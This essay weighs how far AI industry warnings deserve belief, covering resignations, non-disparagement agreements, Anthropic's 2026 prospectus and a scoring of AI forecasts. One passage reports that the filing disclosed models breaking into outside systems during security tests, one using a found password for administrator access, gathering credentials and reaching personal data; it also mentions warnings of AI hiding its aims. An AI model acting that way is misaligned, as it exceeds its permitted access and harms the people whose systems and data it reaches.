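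Employees may go through a similar selection. In *Some of All Fears*, Sharp (2026) describes AI's leaders as well-intentioned ideologues in an echo chamber, with social as well as financial incentives. Sharp sees confirmation bias as far back as OpenAI's caution about GPT-2. Marks says that senior staff are the most worried. This may be because people worry more as they learn more, or because the people who worried most joined Anthropic first and have had the most time to win promotion.

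Selection is therefore a stronger objection than any of the plots, and Alexander's point about dates doesn't answer it, but it has limits. Investors look for founders who expect AI to be powerful, and they have no obvious reason to prefer those who also expect it to be dangerous. LeCun, who doesn't share that fear, raised plenty of money. Investors also didn't choose the academics who answered the surveys, though students who expect great things of AI are presumably more likely to study it. The early believers deserve some credit for their record too. Very few people in 2013 expected machines to settle famous mathematical problems by 2026. The people with unusually high expectations whom investors backed turned out to be right about AI's power, though that doesn't settle whether they are right about its danger.

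### What it cost to speak

Sceptics often ask why people who warn about AI don't resign if they are so frightened. Some have, and Alexander argues that their sacrifices show they aren't trying to raise share prices. He says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) supports the claim that Coxon made a sacrifice but doesn't give its value. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and employees there receive their first shares after six. Three well-known departures differ a good deal in what the speaker risked.

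| | What he stood to lose | What he lost | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | His remaining salary | The same | He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Shares he already owned, worth about $1.7 million | Probably none of those shares | OpenAI dropped its threat after the press reported it |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | His salary and shares due in two months, of unknown value | All of it | He still owns shares in OpenAI |

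Hinton gave up the least. He said he left Google so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, but he was close to retirement and added that Google had behaved responsibly. His warning is credible because he knows the subject and was questioning the value of his own life's work.

Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance, took the largest financial risk for which there is a figure. When he left, OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement never to criticise it. He refused, although he expected to lose his shares as a result, which he put at about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back anyone's shares, but his refusal is no weaker a signal for that, because its strength depends on the loss he expected when he decided, as with Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude.

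The timing is the best evidence of Coxon's sincerity, because a person who wanted to profit from talking up Anthropic would have waited two months. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. His OpenAI shares complicate this a little, since their price might rise if more people believed AI was powerful, but he criticised OpenAI at least as severely and said its staff had not taken in what was at stake. His announcement also drew more than 115 million views within about a day, and an audience that large is useful to anyone who wants to influence the debate, for good or bad reasons.

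Hubinger risked less by staying, because his estimate hardly differed from his employer's. Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Hubinger's other remark, that Anthropic wasn't clearly on track to solve the problem, deserves more weight, because few companies would want a senior scientist to say this in public a few weeks before a share offering.

All of this is evidence about what people believe, and people can give up a fortune for a mistaken belief. Outsiders learn more from a resignation if the person had access to facts that others lack. Coxon did, but he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors. He feared what competitive pressure would make it do later, and an outsider who follows the industry closely may be nearly as well informed about that.

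### How far one warning should move a listener

Step 4 says that a warning from someone who gains by it deserves little belief. How little depends on the warning's likelihood ratio.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that AI companies are close to losing control of a dangerous system. Executives would issue a warning 90% of the time if this were true and 60% of the time if it were false, because some would believe it anyway and others would enjoy the attention. A warning is then 1.5 times as likely if the companies are close to losing control, so hearing one raises the listener's odds from 1:4 to 1.5:4, a probability of about 27%.

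Suppose the listener has a friend at one of the companies. In any year, the friend has a 0.5% chance of resigning in protest if the danger is real and a 0.1% chance if it isn't. Both chances are small, but a protest resignation is five times as likely if the danger is real. If the friend does resign in protest, the odds that the danger is real become 5 to 4, and the listener's estimate rises to 56%.

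A stranger's resignation in the news is much weaker evidence, because reporters cover whoever happens to resign. If the companies employ 2,000 such researchers, the chance that at least one resigns in protest during the year is about 86% even if there is no danger, and almost 100% if there is. The ratio falls to about 1.16, so someone who hears only that a researcher has quit should raise their probability of danger from 20% to 22%. The number of resignations would be far more informative, since this example implies about two a year without the danger and ten with it. Alexander mentions dozens of people who have left over safety. That is suggestive, but the labs have employed thousands of people over several years, and nobody knows how many would have left anyway.

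Warnings from people who talk to each other are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings. Hubinger and Marks work for the same company and have heard many of the same arguments as Coxon. Their support confirms that he described his colleagues' opinions accurately, but it isn't a separate observation of the danger. A listener who multiplied the likelihood ratios for all three would count much of the same evidence three times.

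### Pressure to say less

People in the industry are suspected of overstating danger, but they also have reasons to say too little about it. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed, and those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares back, and released most former employees from the promise.

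Such terms make a former employee's silence almost useless as evidence that they weren't alarmed. Suppose half of alarmed employees would speak out on leaving if they were free to, and employees who weren't alarmed never would. Silence then halves the odds that a leaver was alarmed. If the agreement cuts the proportion who speak to 5%, silence lowers those odds by only a twentieth. Outsiders who don't know about the agreement will be too reassured by how few former employees complain. The same terms make any warning more convincing, because only someone with strong feelings would give up so much to make it. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies asked the industry to stop using non-disparagement agreements to prevent criticism about risks.

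Employers can also influence what their researchers publish. In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to release research on the economic harm AI might do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, complained in a parting message of a conflict between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in response that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish research on them. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic work.

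This dispute supports the distraction theory better than the evidence its defenders usually cite. Less than a year later, OpenAI let its chief scientist warn on its own website that humans might lose control of the future. If the complaints were fair, the company was more comfortable discussing a danger nobody could measure than releasing data on lost jobs, which customers, unions and legislators could have used at once. But there may be a simpler explanation than strategy. A chief scientist is harder to silence than an economist, and OpenAI could not avoid the subject after the Hugging Face attack.

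Coxon says even the warnings about extinction are milder in public than in private. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear. Marks's statement that concern rises with seniority is consistent with this, though it doesn't show that anybody speaks more mildly in public. The companies' conduct is mixed evidence. Nolan reports that both took steps to pause training while they investigated what their models had done in security tests, but that both were reportedly working on more powerful models.

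If executives are more frightened in private than they sound in public, the simplest version of the sales-pitch charge is wrong, because a company that used fear as advertising would have no reason to tone it down. A sceptic could answer that this is Coxon's account of private conversations, which outsiders can't check. Internal messages that nobody expected to be published would be more convincing. Courts and regulators can obtain such messages, which would show whether the people who warn the public say the same thing to each other.

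## What AI companies tell investors, and how their leaders' forecasts turned out

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed one in October 2026, so outsiders can now compare what its executives and staff said in interviews and posts with what the company wrote in a document that shareholders can sue over.

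### What a false sentence costs

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement was false about something material, meaning something a reasonable investor would care about. They can also sue if it was misleading because it left out a material fact. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has few defences, mainly that something else caused the loss. Its directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares are also liable, unless they show they took reasonable care to check the facts.

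Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each. If the price fell to $60 because a false statement came to light, buyers could claim $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion in total.

An executive who makes the same false statement in an interview also takes a risk, because a general rule against fraud covers any statement connected with trading in shares, including shares in private companies. But investors who sue under that rule must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that they lost money because they relied on it. Judges also tend to dismiss lawsuits over vague enthusiasm such as "our model is remarkable", which lawyers call puffery, as opposed to statements of fact such as "our model wrote 90% of our code in September".

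A 1995 law protects companies whose shares are already listed from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as sales projections, if meaningful warnings accompany the statements or the investor can't prove that the speaker knew they were false. The law doesn't cover initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. A company going public can still argue that specific warnings made a forecast harmless, under an older doctrine that judges developed, but it can't be as sure of winning. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to cut predictions from the prospectus and keep measurements.

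SEC staff review a prospectus and ask questions about it, but nobody certifies its accuracy in advance. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. A prospectus is therefore not proof of what it claims, but the penalty for lying in one is heavy.

### From a confidential draft to a listing

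Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. A company can withdraw such a draft at any time, and the public may never hear of it. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, therefore took the announcement as a deliberate signal that Anthropic meant to go public before OpenAI. The signal committed Anthropic to little, because the company could have changed its mind without losing much.

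Days later, Anthropic published a post suggesting that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that this would depend on other leading developers around the world agreeing to it and on someone being able to enforce the agreement. Critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", and the timing gave them a new example. But shareholders usually want growth, so a company that cared only about selling shares would have had little reason to suggest a slowdown that month. Like Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown in September, a post with these conditions is weak evidence either way.

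Anthropic's statements to investors in October are a better test, and they were consistent with the post. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the public filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators unilaterally but that any other slowdown has to involve the whole industry. He also reports that the core of the business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who read both documents would have learned that Anthropic favoured a general slowdown and planned to go as fast as its competitors until there was one.

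Anthropic made the filing public on 26 October. On 10 November it began presenting the offer to investors, with 825 million shares at an expected price of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026). Eight days later it set the price at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Trading began on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* calls a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. The shares rose on a day when American stock indexes were at seven-month lows, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. OpenAI has put off its own offering, probably until next year, according to Barmann (2026), in *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market*.

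A year of warnings clearly didn't put investors off, but there is little sign that it attracted them. In May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, about 21 times its annualised revenue. The November price was about 22 times annualised third-quarter revenue. Sales growth is enough to explain most of the increase in value.

### The filing and the interviews compared

Reporters quickly picked out the most alarming passages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) and *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quote warnings about AI that hides its aims, helps build weapons or acts "at scale without human intervention". *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it might not notice its own research accelerating until afterwards. People at Anthropic had discussed most of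 these subjects before.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What its people said elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern that exists within the company | Dario Amodei put the chance at 10% to 25%; Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10% |
| Alignment | Its ability to measure how well aligned its models are "may decline" | Hubinger said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |
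| Pace | Its models may improve faster than its safety measures | Amodei feared that a group of AI agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months |
| Claude's work | Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September 2026 | Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months |

Amodei and Hubinger gave probabilities and dates when discussing danger, while the passages reporters quoted from the filing describe it only as possible. Mowshowitz found that the filing mentions extinction briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. He thinks Anthropic wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down the danger "quite a lot". This fits Jacob Coxon's complaint that executives soften their public language to sound sensible.

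This caution suggests that Anthropic didn't expect talk of extinction to help it sell shares. Ortutay describes a subtler appeal, in which Anthropic attracts business customers by presenting itself as the responsible company in a dangerous industry. A company can benefit from that reputation without wanting its investors to dwell on the danger.

The pattern reverses for code. Amodei's prediction was bold but loosely worded, while the filing specifies the share of code, the month and the codebase, and the company would be liable if the number were materially false.

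The video that Anthropic made for investors was less restrained. Inquisitr quotes Amodei as saying in it that "if we do this right, we can create an age of miracles". Investors can sue over false statements in such videos too, but this statement would be hard to prove false because Amodei promises miracles only if everything goes well.

### Why ninety pages of warnings prove little

In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) counts 69,800 words in Anthropic's list of risk factors, 50,400 in that of Quantinuum, a maker of quantum computers, and 15,600 in Meta's when it went public as Facebook. A very long list isn't a sign that a company's product might kill everyone, since few people expect quantum computers to do so.

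Lawyers write long lists of risks because an unnecessary warning costs very little, while omitting a necessary one can be ruinous. Suppose a paragraph about some danger would cost a company $100,000 by making investors nervous, and omitting it would lead to $10 billion in damages if the danger came about. The paragraph is then worth including whenever the danger is more likely than 1 in 100,000. A reader who finds it in the prospectus can infer that the company's lawyers thought the danger was at least that likely, a threshold far below 10%.

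A careful company would include the warning whether its product was safe or dangerous, so the warning has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is weak evidence of danger. The penalty for lying doesn't make the warning more informative, because it applies only to statements that could turn out false. A sentence saying that AI "could" cause a catastrophe is true even if the chance is tiny.

The State of AI expected more from the filing. It argued in September that Anthropic had risked little by talking about extinction for five years, and that the company would now have to put its beliefs in a document that its officers signed. It was right about the earlier talk, but by September Anthropic's lawyers had little choice about what to include. The company's chief executive and its head of alignment science had both publicly put the odds of disaster near or above 10%, so leaving the subject out would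 have invited a lawsuit the next time fear of AI lowered the share price. The warning in the prospectus was largely a consequence of the earlier warnings, so it isn't separate evidence that they were true.

Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) says the warning is there because the law requires a company to tell buyers of its shares what could go wrong. The law doesn't require it to tell anybody else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company wrote little about the risks to the rest of society. Many of the warnings that Ortutay quotes end with some version of "could adversely affect our business", because harm to other people belongs in a prospectus only if it also hurts the investment.

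Descriptions of past events are much better evidence. According to Mills, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models got into real outside systems without permission during security tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Investors can sue over both statements if they are false. Companies also have a legal reason not to present past events as possibilities. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue Facebook for describing the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when, the shareholders said, it already had.

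### True figures that give the wrong idea

Financial figures are easier to check than warnings, but they can mislead even when nobody has made them up. In September 2026 many news outlets reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue of $70 billion. Annualised revenue is a recent period's sales scaled up to a full year, usually by multiplying one month's sales by twelve. In October Axios reported that the actual figure was about $50 billion. Its sources said the higher number came from an adjustment that counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does.

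A customer can buy access to an AI model from the developer or through a partner, such as a cloud company, which keeps part of the price. Suppose a developer sells $40 billion a year directly, while its partners sell $30 billion of its services and pass on $10 billion. Its revenue is $70 billion if it counts everything that customers pay and $50 billion if it counts only what it receives, though it has the same amount of money either way. Accountants accept either method, depending mainly on whether the developer or the partner is really the seller.

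OpenAI's $70 billion figure is fairer than its $50 billion figure for comparing it with Anthropic, whose sales figure counts partner sales in full. Anthropic's sales in the third quarter were $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year, which puts OpenAI slightly ahead at $70 billion and well behind at $50 billion. But the higher figure is misleading when compared with OpenAI's own earlier figures, because part of the apparent jump in sales came from a change of method. The Wall Street Journal reported that the lower figure was still about $50 billion at the end of November, although OpenAI described itself as "rapidly growing".

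OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so these numbers come from unnamed sources, and no executive had to sign them. Anthropic's figures were once just as hard to check, but later results allow a rough test of the $47 billion in annualised revenue it announced in May. Mowshowitz reports that revenue grew 45% from the second quarter to the third, so the second quarter must have brought in about $11.6 billion, or $46 billion a year. The announcement was therefore accurate, but anyone who took it as a year's income would have been badly wrong. Channelchek's *Anthropic Files for IPO as Revenue Surges to $16.3 Billion* (2026) gives the actual total for the first half of the year.

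Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same six months, but most of it was an accounting entry. The company had issued debt that investors could exchange for shares, and the value of that debt rose as the shares became more valuable. Its operating loss was $693 million, and Mowshowitz calculates that $3.9 billion more cash came in than went out. Critics and admirers of the company can therefore each quote an accurate figure that supports their view.

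### Claims to use AI that didn't exist

American authorities have punished companies for simpler falsehoods. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used clients' personal data in an AI system that predicted which companies would do well, but it hadn't built such a system. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser and couldn't support the claim. The two firms paid a total of $400,000 without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

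In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with defrauding investors, and the SEC sued him. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that the app used AI to complete purchases on any website. Prosecutors alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in a Philippine call centre were filling in the orders by hand. Nate was a private company, so the case shows that founders can face fraud charges without publishing a prospectus.

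In both cases, the authorities could compare a claim about the present with the facts inside the company. They would find it much harder to punish a frontier lab, whose AI plainly exists, for exaggerating how much better that AI will be next year. Fines as small as Delphia's are also unlikely to worry a company that hopes to raise billions. The law therefore does least to deter exaggeration in forecasts, and outsiders mostly have to judge them by comparing earlier forecasts with what happened.

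### Ninety per cent of whose code?

Amodei made one of the best-known recent forecasts at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, on 10 March 2025. He expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months and thought it might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. The first deadline passed in September 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the forecast as missed.

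Amodei didn't accept that. In October 2025 he said at a conference run by the software company Salesforce that his forecast had already come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. Nobody outside those companies could confirm this. A year later Anthropic put a similar number in its registration statement. *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026) was among the first to report it. The filing made Amodei's claim much more believable, but its figure is for September 2026 and can't show whether the claim was true eleven months earlier.

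He didn't specify whose code he meant. If he meant Anthropic's own code, the filing confirms that he was right within 18 months, and he may have been right much sooner. Anthropic is one of the companies most devoted to AI programming, so its result is weak evidence about code worldwide. Most listeners probably thought he meant programming in general, and on that reading he was too early.

The filing measures contributions to Anthropic's codebase, not the share of programmers' work that AI has taken over. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Anthropic also told investors that the amount of code contributed per engineer each day was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If the average engineer contributed 1 unit a day in 2024 and 45 units in 2026, and Claude wrote 90% of the new total, people would still be writing 4.5 units, or 4.5 times as much as in 2024.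 They would be writing less than in 2024 only if Claude's share were above about 98%. A share of 90% may therefore mean that Claude writes a great deal of code that nobody would have written before, rather than that programmers have stopped writing code.

Decisions may also be harder to hand over to AI than coding. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports Anthropic's September 2026 estimate of how much of the work on its next models Claude leads. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models and said that people supervised the work. If the estimate is right, Claude writes over 90% of the code but leads only about a quarter of the research and development. Someone who heard in March 2025 that AI would soon write nearly all code might have expected it to lead a much larger share.

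### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. He found that company leaders, who gain from optimistic forecasts, had been only slightly too optimistic, while nearly everyone else had expected too little progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts did better but were still too cautious.

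Todd used several sets of forecasts. He published some himself in March 2025, and that August he joined LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer numerical questions about AI.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
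| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open mathematical problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of AI researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

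The error about mathematics is the most striking. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, although listeners had reason to discount his forecast because he invests in AI companies.

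According to Todd, a listener would have done well to assume that whatever leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. This is much more useful than ignoring the leaders' forecasts. A listener who knows roughly how much a speaker exaggerates can correct for it, as listeners do in Crawford and Sobel's model. Company leaders also see models that the public hasn't yet tried, and this knowledge may have improved their forecasts more than their bias distorted them.

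The AI Forecast Ledger seems to contradict Todd, since it found that only one of five settled forecasts had come true, the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were Amodei's on code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's older claim that radiologists would soon be obsolete. The two verdicts differ mainly because of method. The Ledger collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme, and marks each one as a hit or a miss, so a forecast that comes true three months late counts the same as one that never does. Todd asked how far off people were, which is more useful for planning, but the Ledger's approach is a fairer test of whether to believe a particular deadline.

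People with no company to sell also predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a group that included the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described AI reaching superintelligence within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a development that the scenario places a year ahead takes between 16 and 18 months. Because the group wanted to warn people about AI rather than sell it, its error makes it hard to attribute all of the company leaders' over-optimism to money. However, Kokotajlo probably kept his shares in OpenAI, and a group that warns of danger may also benefit from predicting that the danger is close.

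Sceptics can be badly wrong even when they have no financial stake. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked the claims of Zitron, a popular critic of the industry. Zitron said in November 2024 that Meta was dying, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu owns AI companies only through ordinary index funds and some start-up investments. One critic's record can't represent all critics, but critics, like executives addressing investors, have an incentive to say what their audience likes to hear, which for critics is that the industry is failing.

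Todd's scoring has weaknesses too. He argued in 2025 that AI might match human abilities by 2030, and readers accused him of believing company hype, so he gains if the optimists turn out to be right. He does publish his errors, including a revenue forecast for 2026 that will probably prove too high. Leaders also tend to make their predictions in interviews, in looser language than the questions put to a panel, so anyone who scores them has to decide what they meant. The revenue results depend partly on how companies count sales through partners.

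A more serious problem is that the answers to most of the questions depended on the same thing, which was how fast AI improved. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would keep improving at the faster rate it had reached in 2024 or fall back to the older one. It kept to the faster rate, so people who expected rapid progress did well on mathematics, programming and revenue. Their correct forecasts are therefore closer to one success than to several. Somebody who always predicts rapid progress will seem to forecast well in any fast period, so only a slow period would show whether company leaders can tell the two apart. The effects on national output and employment came more slowly, and most forecasters were right to expect little change by now.

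Eighteen months is also too short to show how errors grow as forecasts look further ahead. A six-month forecast that comes true after 18 months is a year late, but it has also taken three times as long as predicted. If leaders are typically up to a year late, something they expect in three years will take three to four. If things typically take up to three times as long as they say, it could take nine. Amodei's warning about agents taking over much of the internet is another short-range forecast, due between March and September 2027.
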